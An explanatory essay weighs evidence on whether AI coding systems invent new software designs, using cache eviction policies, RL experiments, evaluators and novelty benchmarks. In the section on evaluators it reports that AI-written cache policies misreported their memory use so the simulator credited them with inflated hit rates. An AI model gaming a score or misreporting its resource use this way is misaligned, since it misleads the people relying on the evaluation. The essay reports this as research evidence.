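# Evidence for and against AI systems producing new software designs

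## What counts as a new software design, and how a model comes to write one

A software design is the set of choices that determine how a program works: its algorithm (its step-by-step method), its components, and how they fit together. The design does not include the code's constants or wording. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a great deal of code, and people who study them disagree about whether any of it contains new designs. Some think a model only recombines solutions from its training data. Others think models can invent designs, and a third group thinks they can do so only where a computer can score the result. A fair part of this disagreement is about what "new" means, which is easier to define using one small program that changes step by step.

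### One cache, four depths of change

The program is a cache, a small fast store that holds copies of data from a larger, slower one. When the cache is full and a new item arrives, a rule called the eviction algorithm determines which item to discard. Among the classic rules, all of them short, first in, first out (FIFO) discards the item that has been in the cache longest. Least recently used (LRU) discards the item that has gone longest without a request, and least frequently used (LFU) discards the item with the fewest requests. Engineers judge a rule mainly by its miss ratio, the fraction of requests that are for items not in the cache.

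Suppose a cache runs LRU and refuses any file above one megabyte. An engineer could then do any of the following:

1. **Adjust a threshold.** The limit goes up to two megabytes, and everything else works as before.
2. **Add a component.** The cache keeps a list of items it recently discarded, and an item that comes back gets a longer stay.
3. **Replace the eviction algorithm.** LRU goes, and in comes, say, S3-FIFO, an algorithm from 2023 with a small entry queue that filters out items nobody requests twice.
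4. **Redesign the arrangement.** The single cache becomes two tiers of memory, one fast and one slow, with separate policies for where data starts out and when it moves.

Changing the threshold is tuning, and hardly anyone would call it a new design. The two-tier arrangement would count as one for almost everyone, provided nobody had built it before. People disagree about the cases in between. Adding a list of discarded items is a structural change because it changes how the program works, but the idea is more than twenty years old and many engineers would call adding it routine. A replacement algorithm is a new design if the algorithm is new, and otherwise a sensible upgrade.

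The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how deep a design change is. *SIEVE is Simpler than LRU* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2024) builds on a decades-old algorithm, FIFO-Reinsertion, which keeps cached items in a queue, each with one bit that records whether it has been requested. To make room, the cache checks the oldest item. It evicts the item if the bit is off; otherwise it clears the bit and moves the item to the front of the queue, among the new arrivals. SIEVE leaves the item in place and moves a pointer along instead. Retained items no longer mix with new ones, so the cache soon checks the new items and evicts the unpopular ones. Adding SIEVE to five production libraries took fewer than 20 changed lines on average, yet it had a lower miss ratio than nine leading algorithms on more than 45% of 1,559 recorded workloads. The next-best algorithm had the lowest miss ratio on 15%.

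Programs from an AI search tend to mix changes of different depths. In *CACHEFORGE*, Mhapsekar, Aslrousta and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite eviction policies for processor caches, and they compare one result item by item with the human-designed policy it was based on. The human policy predicts reuse from a weighted set of features. The rewritten version retunes most of these, drops six, adds four, and contains a single item that the researchers mark as a novelty, a mask over part of the instruction address. One person could call this a new policy and another a heavily tuned old one. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to label single edits instead of whole programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) uses nine labels, among them hyperparameter tuning (adjusting settings), composition and architectural change, and one edit can carry several.

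Depth can also affect results. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ran a search in which LRU selected eight candidates for eviction and the model wrote only the function that chose among them. Across ten workloads, the best policy had 0.05% to 7.76% fewer misses than FIFO, compared with 0.04% to 7.53% fewer for plain LRU. When the model could rewrite the whole policy, the range was 1.2% to 13.66%. Ten workloads is a small sample, but the narrow search left almost no room to improve on LRU.

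### New to whom, and good for what

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who wrote about creativity and computers for decades. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone mending a frayed sleeve. The girl is creative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. She would be less creative if an adult had steered the conversation and given her parts of the idea.

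A machine's design can be new to the model (absent from its training data and from anything users showed it) or new to the world (nobody has produced it before). Anything new to the world is also new to the model, but a design that is new to the model may already exist elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a design is new to the model, because developers of leading models seldom publish their training data. Mhapsekar and colleagues list dead-block prediction, a way of spotting data that will not be used again, among the novel components, and remark that the system "rediscovers" a classical mechanism. The models had very probably read about it, so they may have recalled it rather than rediscovered it.

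In a weaker sense, a design is new if it is new to the program at hand. *Spotlights* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for possible improvements in existing software. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the system found where the code selects an eviction policy and proposed adding S3-FIFO as an option. The suggestion may well be good, but S3-FIFO had been published three years earlier.

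Novelty alone is easy to achieve. A rule that evicts files by the third letter of their names is probably new, but nobody needs it. A better threshold can save a company money without being new in any interesting sense. Boden therefore reserves "creative" for what is new, surprising and valuable. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a test of creativity in code, multiplies a score for correctness by a score for novelty, so a zero on either gives zero overall.

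### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes three ways in which people arrive at new ideas. Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a solar system. Exploration stays within an existing style of thinking and finds things that its rules always allowed but nobody had noticed. Transformation changes or drops one of the rules. For example, chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates the three as operations for a computer: change the source material, change the solution while keeping the rules, or change the rules about what may count as a solution.

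In a cache, a rule that weighs recency and frequency together is a combination. Trying every scoring formula that can be built from a fixed list of facts about each item is exploration. SIEVE could count as a small transformation, because it drops the rule in LRU and FIFO that the next item evicted is always the one at the tail of the queue. But Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) count SIEVE among the "delicate recombinations" of existing approaches in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, which the same group wrote before *Vulcan*.

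Boden argues that any rule change, however trivial, makes possible something that was impossible before, so there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, and somebody has to judge whether a given change is superficial. She compares two early programs that evolved pictures, which differ in roughly the way that tuning differs from structural change. William Latham's program could make only minor changes, such as altering a numerical parameter, and the pictures kept his style. Karl Sims's could also nest one whole picture-making program inside another, and its images often looked nothing like the ones they evolved from.

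The two sides of the dispute tend to have different kinds in mind. Sceptics often mean transformation. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) grants that models might combine and explore, but rules out transformation because of how developers train them. Google DeepMind (2026), which is not sceptical about AI, sets a similarly high bar for true invention. Its program AlphaGo became famous for move 37, which astonished experts in the board game Go, but the company now writes that original invention would mean devising a game as deep as Go. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37 as exploration. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, has used his own ranking, which rises from interpolation to extrapolation to invention, as Budd and Scarfe (2026) recount in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*.

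People who think well of the models are more often thinking of new combinations of known ideas. The software writer Jon Udell, whom Willison (2024) quotes, does not expect genuinely novel ideas from the models, but he thinks such ideas are very rare anywhere and that most creative acts recombine known ones.

In *Horizontal Innovation Requires More Than Novel Outputs* (Mind Matters, June 2026), the engineer Georgios Mappouras accepts that combining two known methods can be real innovation but denies that AI systems do even that. In his example, people created the chess engine by combining tree search with pruning, and the surprising moves it then found were new outputs of an old algorithm. He argues that language models likewise search a space that people designed. The distinction between a new algorithm and a new output is clear for chess, where the output is a move, but much less clear when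 the output is itself an algorithm, such as one for cache eviction.

### How a model comes to write code

A model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text and code in short pieces (tokens). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. This quantity is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* approaches zero. Public code contains LRU many times in every common programming language, so a pretrained model can write it out fluently. Whether this sort of training can lead to anything beyond its material is disputed, but it does supply a rich store of knowledge about the world, which earlier systems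 lacked. In 2009 Boden thought combination the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for a computer, because a program without such knowledge cannot tell an apt combination from a pointless one.

Reinforcement learning comes next, and it needs no reference solution. Developers set tasks that a program can check, such as writing a function that passes a set of tests, and have the model attempt each one many times. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. A program that passes the check is rewarded whether it is a textbook solution or appears nowhere in the pretraining data. But the model has to write such a program first, because training can only reinforce attempts the model makes.

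The trained model can then work as an agent that writes code, runs it, reads the errors or scores, and tries again. The software around it, with its prompts, tools, memory and budget, is called the scaffold. The weights usually stay fixed during this work, but the model's input changes to include the results of experiments that no training document contained.

An evolutionary coding agent keeps a pool of programs instead of a single draft. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead*, Dwivedula and colleagues started GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, with two one-line cache eviction rules, LRU and LFU. In each round, the model wrote 25 scoring functions, a simulator tested them on a recorded workload, and the two best so far went into the next prompt. After 20 rounds, the best function gave an item 20 points per past request, subtracted points for age and size, and added points if the cache had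 discarded the item before. It then applied bonuses and penalties based on how the item compared with the rest of the cache. Eight of these searches cost about $7 in model fees.

### Evaluators, baselines and contamination

The simulator in that loop is an evaluator, a program that automatically checks or scores a candidate. The loop keeps whatever raises the score, including mistakes. In the *Vulcan* experiments, several of the freely written policies, including the top scorer, reported 16 bytes of bookkeeping per item but used up to 40. The simulator used the reported figure to calculate the remaining space, so these caches held more than they should have and their hit rates rose. Dwivedula and colleagues repaired the policies by hand before arriving at the 1.2% to 13.66% above. A stricter evaluator can prevent some of these errors. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided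 Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for ways to shrink the memory that a language model keeps of its earlier text. Its evaluator rejects any policy of the main type that does not keep exactly the permitted number of entries, so such a policy cannot win by discarding nothing.

A score can be accurate and still be the wrong one to optimize. When Mhapsekar and colleagues ranked thousands of generated policies by hit rate, programs ran more slowly under many of the top-ranked policies than under the human-designed ones.

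Those human-designed policies are baselines, the existing methods that researchers compare a new one with, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the new method looks like an improvement. The winner of the $7 search compares very well with FIFO. It also at least matched all fourteen human-designed algorithms in the comparison on the workload it was trained on, and beat them all on 48% of the workloads in the same collection. On average across that collection, it came second to an algorithm from 1998.

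Contamination is the presence of a test's problems or answers in a model's training data. A model that has read about S3-FIFO can recall it when someone asks for a better cache eviction rule, and the evaluator will score it as highly as an invention. To avoid this, researchers can use problems that appeared after the training data ends, or write new ones. Wang and colleagues write new problems for part of their test. They take a solved problem, forbid the technique its solution relied on, and repeat until the solving model fails.

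Experiments can therefore test on which problems AI systems produce new designs, at which depth of change, and with how much human help. The help is easy to overlook. In the $7 search, people decided that the policy would be a scoring function attached to a priority queue, and they listed the facts it could use so as to cover everything that existing policies use. The winning program uses a record of recently discarded items, but the researchers had included that record in the list, and the model supplied the formula for using it. The researchers also wrote that entirely new structures may still require human insight.

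Boden reports the same objection to BACON, a family of programs from the 1970s onwards that recovered laws of physics from experimental data. The objection is that their designers had "spoon-fed" them the question of which mathematical pattern fitted, whereas the early physicists' great step was to ask whether there was any such pattern to find. In *Vulcan*, the developers decide how the system divides into parts, when each policy runs and what carries out its decisions. Dwivedula and colleagues left these choices to developers for safety, so their main results cannot show whether a model could have redesigned these aspects of the system.

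## The case that models only recombine what they have seen

In its strongest form, this view holds that a model takes both the parts of a program and the ways of joining them from its training data, and that credit for anything new to the world belongs to the people who set up the problem or to a search that tried enough candidates. Few people who hold the view think that models merely copy. Georgios Mappouras, the engineer who used the chess example, denies that AI systems have invented any new method. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, argued in 2025 that the models' lack of discoveries was itself the evidence for the view. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim about reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and back it with experiments.

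### Likely continuations

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards how often each token comes next in similar text. This objective does not reward writing a better program than the ones in the data. If a programmer made a brilliant and unusual choice, training on it only makes the model slightly more likely to predict that choice. A model trained this way and asked for a cache eviction rule should therefore write least recently used (LRU), or something close to it.

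This is a good reason to expect familiar programs, but it makes unfamiliar ones unlikely rather than impossible. Suppose a new design requires three unusual choices, and the model makes each of them one time in ten. About one attempt in 1,000 contains all three, and anyone with an automatic evaluator can test that many. A design that requires ten such choices turns up once in ten billion attempts, which is too many to test. If so, models should find small departures from known designs fairly often and large ones almost never.

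A model needs far fewer attempts if it can take the steps one at a time. In an evolutionary coding agent, an unusual choice that has raised the score becomes part of the next prompt. If each of ten steps has a one in ten chance of success, completing them all takes around a hundred attempts instead of ten billion. This works only when each step raises the score by itself, so the agent still can't reach a design that is worse than the old one until its last piece is in place.

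The training objective does seem to matter, though. *Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models did better on small tests of creativity when trained to predict several tokens ahead instead of one.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning looks like a way out, but it can only reinforce programs that the model already writes now and then. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work through what happens otherwise in GRPO, a common training algorithm. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

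advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Training of this kind might therefore only help a model find answers it could already find, in fewer attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it might solve A in 90% of attempts and never solve B. The trained model's pass@1 is then 45%, compared with 11% for the base model. The chance of at least one success in *k*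 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate on one attempt. Given 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A, and it solves B with probability 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%. Its pass@256 is therefore close to 100%, while the trained model's is 50% because it never solves B.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one run they trained a model with seven billion parameters (weights) and tested it on 821 maths problems that it had not trained on:

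| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A model can guess the answer to a maths problem, so some of the base model's successes might be luck. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest school-level problems the base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. Programs are better evidence, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. In one set of 51 contest problems, the model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 20 after it, including 19 of the original 23.

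Other experiments support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts, although longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), some models had learned to work through arithmetic problems only forwards, some only backwards, and some both ways. With reinforcement learning, the one-method models improved on the problems that suited their method and hardly at all on the rest. The two-method models learned when to use each method but did not learn a new one.

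Yue and colleagues suspect that this limit comes from what the base model already tends to write. There are so many possible texts that an attempt the base model is very unlikely to produce is usually nonsense. Such attempts fail, and training makes them even rarer. The researchers don't think the limit is permanent. They suggest longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment, and they found that a small model does gain new abilities when it trains on a stronger model's worked solutions.

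### Replies from longer training

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wanted problems that the base model could not solve. They wrote new puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a text language for the factories. A program in this language has only two kinds of working part. One removes the first colour on the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept the tapes that contain a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A four-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

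Training with pass-or-fail rewards did not work, as the formula predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and returned to pass-or-fail rewards once the model was producing an occasional full solution. For about 450 steps it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose rapidly to nearly 100%. Although 128 attempts is not many, 12,800 failures without a success put the base model's average success rate below roughly 1 in 4,000.

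The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a full solution. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and sorted the tests by Boden's three kinds of creativity. The trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, up from almost none. On harder versions of familiar problems, its success rate fell from 50–75% at the easiest of the new levels to single digits at the hardest. Its success rate stayed near zero on the tests meant to require transformation, such as simulating balls that bounce in a perfectly repeating path. These tests use Boden's term loosely, since they don't change any rule about what counts as a solution, but the model clearly failed on the cases least like its training.

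In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) generated all the pretraining data themselves, so they knew what the base model had seen. Their small model learned to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, for example *ae* to *c*, or *bc* to *a*. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to a single letter, rewarding only the correct final letter. The model had to answer within a length limit that was often too tight for working one step at a time. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

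Because every step was recorded, the researchers could see how the model did this. It had started to merge steps, going straight from *bae* to *a*, which its pretraining data never showed. Merged steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of this change. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw the same thing in an ordinary language model they trained to simplify logic circuits. Of 160 circuits too long for single steps, the model solved 57 within 16 attempts, and every solution contained a merged step. It had previously rarely solved such circuits in 1,024 attempts.

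So reinforcement learning can do more than make old answers more frequent. But the merged steps consist entirely of known ones, so this may still be recombination. Merged steps also never appeared reliably when the pretraining data contained few chains of shortening steps. Cai and colleagues raised the limit by giving models a few worked solutions from a stronger model before each round of reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, the new ideas presumably came from the stronger model.

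The pass@k results also support the recombination view less strongly than they appear to. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts may have recalled the answer or worked out a design it never saw, and pass@k does not distinguish between the two. One success in 256 is also often enough for someone with an evaluator. The $7 search for a cache policy, for example, tried 500 candidates. The models trained in these experiments are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so applying the results to the leading models takes some extrapolation.

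### So much knowledge and so few discoveries

In a February 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, Wyeth reasoned from what language models had produced rather than from how they are trained. He argued that the models had memorized more than any person could, across every science, and that someone who knew that much ought to keep noticing connections that specialists miss. Yet as far as he could tell, they had not produced any theorem that anyone cared about or any new scientific insight. He concluded that they lacked something that people use to make discoveries.

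Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, replied with a second-hand story about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis and could find no help online. A language model offered an explanation for the problem and suggested a change, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it must be online, but they could not find it even when they knew what to look for. One second-hand story is weak evidence, but it suggests why small inventions might go uncounted, since people who receive one are likely to assume the model had read it.

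AI systems have found new algorithms for some of the best-known problems in computer science, so critics can no longer argue that there are no discoveries. The argument now depends on how many discoveries there are and in which fields. The best-known successes are in fields where a computer can check the answer, while a model's knowledge extends to every field. If discovery required only knowledge, the successes should be spread across more fields.

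### New outputs from an old search

Mappouras, in Mind Matters, calls surprising results like his chess engine's moves "output novelty". Another of his examples is an evolutionary algorithm that designs an electronic circuit by trying resistor and capacitor values and keeping the best. It may settle on values no engineer would have picked, but people supplied the objective and the method of generating, scoring and keeping candidates. His examples of real invention include the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into frequencies, and backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn.

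The circuit example is a case of tuning, but a search over programs can change the design. The fast Fourier transform, for example, is a short program. If a language model had been the first to write it, it would have been both the model's output and a new method. His point that language models search a space people designed also applies to human programmers. Anyone who writes Python works in a space that other people designed, and that space contains every algorithm a computer can run.

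His description may still fit most of what the systems produce, and experts who examined agents' machine-learning methods found many recombined baselines. He is also right that people usually choose the objective. That is a reason to give them some of the credit for a new algorithm, but the algorithm is still new.

### Attempts to measure novelty

These disputes would be easier to settle if somebody could measure how new a program is. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, NeoCoder, which bans techniques, as CreativeBench does. The researchers took 199 of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and collected 30 human solutions to each. They had GPT-4 solve each problem, banned one of the techniques it had used, and repeated this up to five times. They then gave the problems and bans to various models. A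 program scored only if it worked and respected the bans, and its score was the share of its techniques that appeared in none of the 30 human solutions.

GPT-4, a leading model at the time, did badly. With no bans, it solved about 16% of the problems, and on average 4.5% of the techniques in its programs did not appear in the human solutions. With five bans, that share rose to 15.3%, but no program both worked and respected the bans. GPT-4's combined score never went above 1.4%.

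GPT-4 is long out of date, so only the method is still of interest, and it measures something rather shallow. The techniques include for loops, if statements and recursion. In one example from Lu and colleagues, recursion counts as new because 30 people did not use it to find the longest run of zeros in a list, although recursion is almost as old as programming. GPT-4 also identified the techniques, including those in its own programs.

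Another approach compares a model's output with its training data, which is possible for the few models whose developers publish that data. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* scores novelty as 2*uq*/(*u* + *q*), where *u* is the fraction of a text's short word sequences that never occur in the training data and *q* is a quality score. A text with *u* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2 gets 0.3, so originality can't make up for poor quality. By this measure, text from some base models was less novel than human writing from the internet, as one would expect from the argument about the training objective. Larger models and further training raised the scores, mainly because quality improved.

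The tasks were stories, poems and creative uses of tools, and the measure would work poorly for software design. Renaming the variables in LRU would create many unseen sequences without changing the algorithm, while SIEVE, which takes only a few changed lines, would create very few.

Schapiro and colleagues built an artificial network of concepts joined by labelled links, rather than using real text, and trained models of 1 million to 100 million parameters on the individual links. The models then had to find a path between two concepts, using some labels and avoiding others. A path counted as more novel if it was longer and its labels were rarer. It counted as more useful if it met more requirements, but useless if it broke any. The creativity score was novelty times usefulness. As the requirements increased, the paths became less novel at all three model sizes. The researchers conclude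 that the long-term creative potential of current language models is in doubt.

That is a lot to infer from models this small, and the researchers acknowledge the size limit. The trade-off may also have little to do with language models. Each added requirement rules out some paths, so the most novel remaining path can't become more novel, whether a person or a model is searching. The researchers describe the trade-off as a feature of creative algorithms in general, so it is a poor reason to rank models below people.

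*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring new designs, because it uses real engineering and scientific tasks and scores performance gain and novelty separately. Performance gain is a solution's score minus the best known score. Novelty is the solution's distance from the most similar known solution. GPT-5 estimates this distance by comparing the two methods on six aspects, and the researchers convert its ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. A solution that is better and different counts as a breakthrough, while one that is different but much worse counts as a failed exploration.

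Zhang and colleagues ran three agent scaffolds on ten tasks, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model. No agent beat the best human solution on any task, and on two tasks none of them produced a valid submission. Average novelty was between 47 and 57, depending on the scaffold. The agent that came closest to the human record fitted circles into a square almost as well, but its novelty score was only 25. The researchers conclude that the agents had enough new ideas but could not turn them into programs that worked reliably.

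If that is right, it counts against the recombination view, but the novelty score isn't reliable enough to support that conclusion. The highest novelty score, 83, went to an image-classification program that scored close to zero on its task, where the best human entry had scored almost 100. A crude method that no serious competitor would submit can get a high novelty score because it is far from every known solution. In a further test with the circles, novelty rose when the researchers made the model's choices more random.

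## The case that models can invent, and the view that they do so only where results can be scored

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, thinks models have begun to move from recombining known mathematics to producing new mathematics. His evidence is that ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal models have found more than ten new solutions worth publishing in journals, as The Decoder reports. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that mathematicians have also noticed models making surprising connections between subfields. The case that models can invent software usually starts with the evaluator, a program that throws away a model's failures, because it can make even a model that is nearly always wrong useful.

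### A model that is rarely right

Suppose a model writes a new and better cache eviction algorithm in one attempt out of 10,000, and something useless in the rest. The model is too unreliable to rely on for advice, but if a simulator scores every attempt, 30,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9999^30,000). The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success, so at one cent per attempt, the new algorithm costs about $100 on average. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, includes this measure in a survey of ways to compare agents. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) argues more generally that unreliable answers are acceptable when checking is far easier than generating.

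Real models gain a lot from extra attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small model found at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of maths problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.44% with 10,000. AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, solved almost nothing on the first try, over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Current models need far fewer attempts on problems like these, but extra attempts still raise their chance of solving harder ones.

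The evaluator has to accept useless programs less often than the model produces real improvements. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the evaluator wrongly accepts one useless program in 1,000, those 10,000 attempts yield about one real improvement and ten false ones. In the maths experiment, the researchers tried two less reliable checks, picking answers by majority vote or with a second model that rated them. With either method, results stopped improving after about 100 attempts, although more attempts kept producing correct answers to problems the model had not yet solved.

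Budd and Scarfe argue in an essay that current models are not truly creative. If a person has to look through a thousand outputs to find a good one, they say, anything interesting comes from the person. They add that a monkey that happened to type *Hamlet* would not be its author, because the same process would almost never produce it again. Olivia Buzek of IBM said something similar about the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 that an AI model settled in July 2026. Buzek said that a person could have solved it, and that "the model tried more things."

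The comparison with the monkey fails on the numbers, though. A monkey with 27 keys types a given line of 40 characters about once in 10^57 attempts, while the model in the example needs 10^4. Sifting accounts for a factor of 10^4, and the model's knowledge has to account for the remaining 10^53. The model also passes Budd and Scarfe's own test, since another 30,000 attempts would very probably produce another success. It also matters who sifts and when, because a programmer can write an evaluator that recognises a good cache policy before having any idea what that policy will look like.

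Budd and Scarfe accept that a model paired with external checks has produced more creative results than larger models alone. They think the checks supply the understanding that the model lacks. If so, a better model should make little difference to the number of candidates a search needs. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, Kohli says that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent, needs far fewer candidates than its predecessor, FunSearch. The two systems differ in more than their models, so this is only weak evidence that the proposals have improved.

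### What self-play reached in Go

AlphaGo learned partly from games between people, but its 2017 successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules. In each position, AlphaZero samples many continuations, guided by a neural network that estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. This search gives better estimates than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to match them, and the improved network then guides a better search. In this way, AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play. In chess, it developed strategies of its own, such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board.

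Reinforcement learning combined with search can therefore reach ideas that nobody wrote down. Budd and Scarfe agree that AlphaZero does not merely recombine human ideas, since it never received any. But they reply that its inventions are confined to one game at a time, because it can learn chess or Go but cannot carry anything over from one to the other. Even within Go, such systems' understanding seems patchy. In 2022, researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a system stronger than AlphaGo. The program played Go badly, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo by provoking blunders. Such tricks still worked 17.5% of the time after KataGo's developers trained it against them.

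These failures are good evidence against general understanding, but they don't make the edge-pawn strategy less new. A bigger problem for the argument is that Go differs from programming. Someone wins every game of Go, so even two random players supply successes to reinforce, but a language model can fail all 16 attempts at a hard programming problem. As the formula for advantage showed, it then learns nothing from them. The analogy works better for tasks like cache eviction, where one candidate nearly always has a lower miss ratio than another.

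### Human inventors also recombine

If people invent by recombining existing ideas, a model's program can contain familiar parts and still be an invention. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Commercial Innovation* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) presents an economic model in which innovators search through combinations of existing knowledge. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides some evidence that people do invent this way. People set nearly all of its first 77 records, and METR (2026) attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to methods imported directly from elsewhere, 3.0-fold to adapted methods and 1.6-fold to methods invented in the contest. One of those inventions combines a technique from 2017 with ideas from a recent paper.

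In reply, Budd and Scarfe distinguish inspired work from derivative work. An inspired inventor understands how the borrowed ideas developed and can extend them, while a derivative system combines them without that understanding. They illustrate this with Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing among variants. One series of choices led to a skull, drawn by a small network with well-organised parts. Changing one number in the network opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. When researchers trained a network of the same kind to reproduce a Picbreeder image directly, it drew an almost identical picture, but its internal structure was badly disorganised.

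Two identical cache policies are equally new and equally good, no matter how tangled the system that wrote one of them is. So the distinction is little help in judging whether a given design is an invention. It may be more useful for predicting what the system can do next, because Budd and Scarfe expect a derivative system to fail when it has nothing similar to copy, and researchers can test that.

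Other sceptics accept that recombination can be valuable but doubt how far it goes. *it's in the literature*, a post on the blog Back of Mind, questions whether recombination produced the era-defining breakthroughs in mathematics and whether it will work as well in other sciences. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorts AI's advances in mathematics into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. But much good human mathematics would fit the same two categories. Anyone who sets a higher standard for models needs to show how many human designs meet it.

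### Why a cheap score might be necessary

Someone could accept all of this and still expect models to invent only in a few areas. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives the best-known reason. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. For others the two take about equally long, as with adding two 900-digit numbers, and for some the check takes far longer. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. From this, Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, derives a "law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

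- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks real quality.
- Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

Fast checks that run in parallel allow many rounds of training or search. Accurate checks keep those rounds moving toward better solutions, and ranking the solutions rewards partial progress. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. Cache eviction on recorded workloads has nearly all of them. The decision to divide a large program into separate services has almost none, because engineers disagree about what is best and may learn only years later whether they chose well.

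People can move this boundary by doing work beforehand that makes a task easier to check, such as writing a thorough set of tests. But Alperen Keles points out that such tests check only the facts somebody chose to state, and that two people would probably write different tests for the same system. The same weakness affects one of Wei's own examples, that a layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site could handle ten times as many users or how hard it would be to change, both of which depend heavily on the design.

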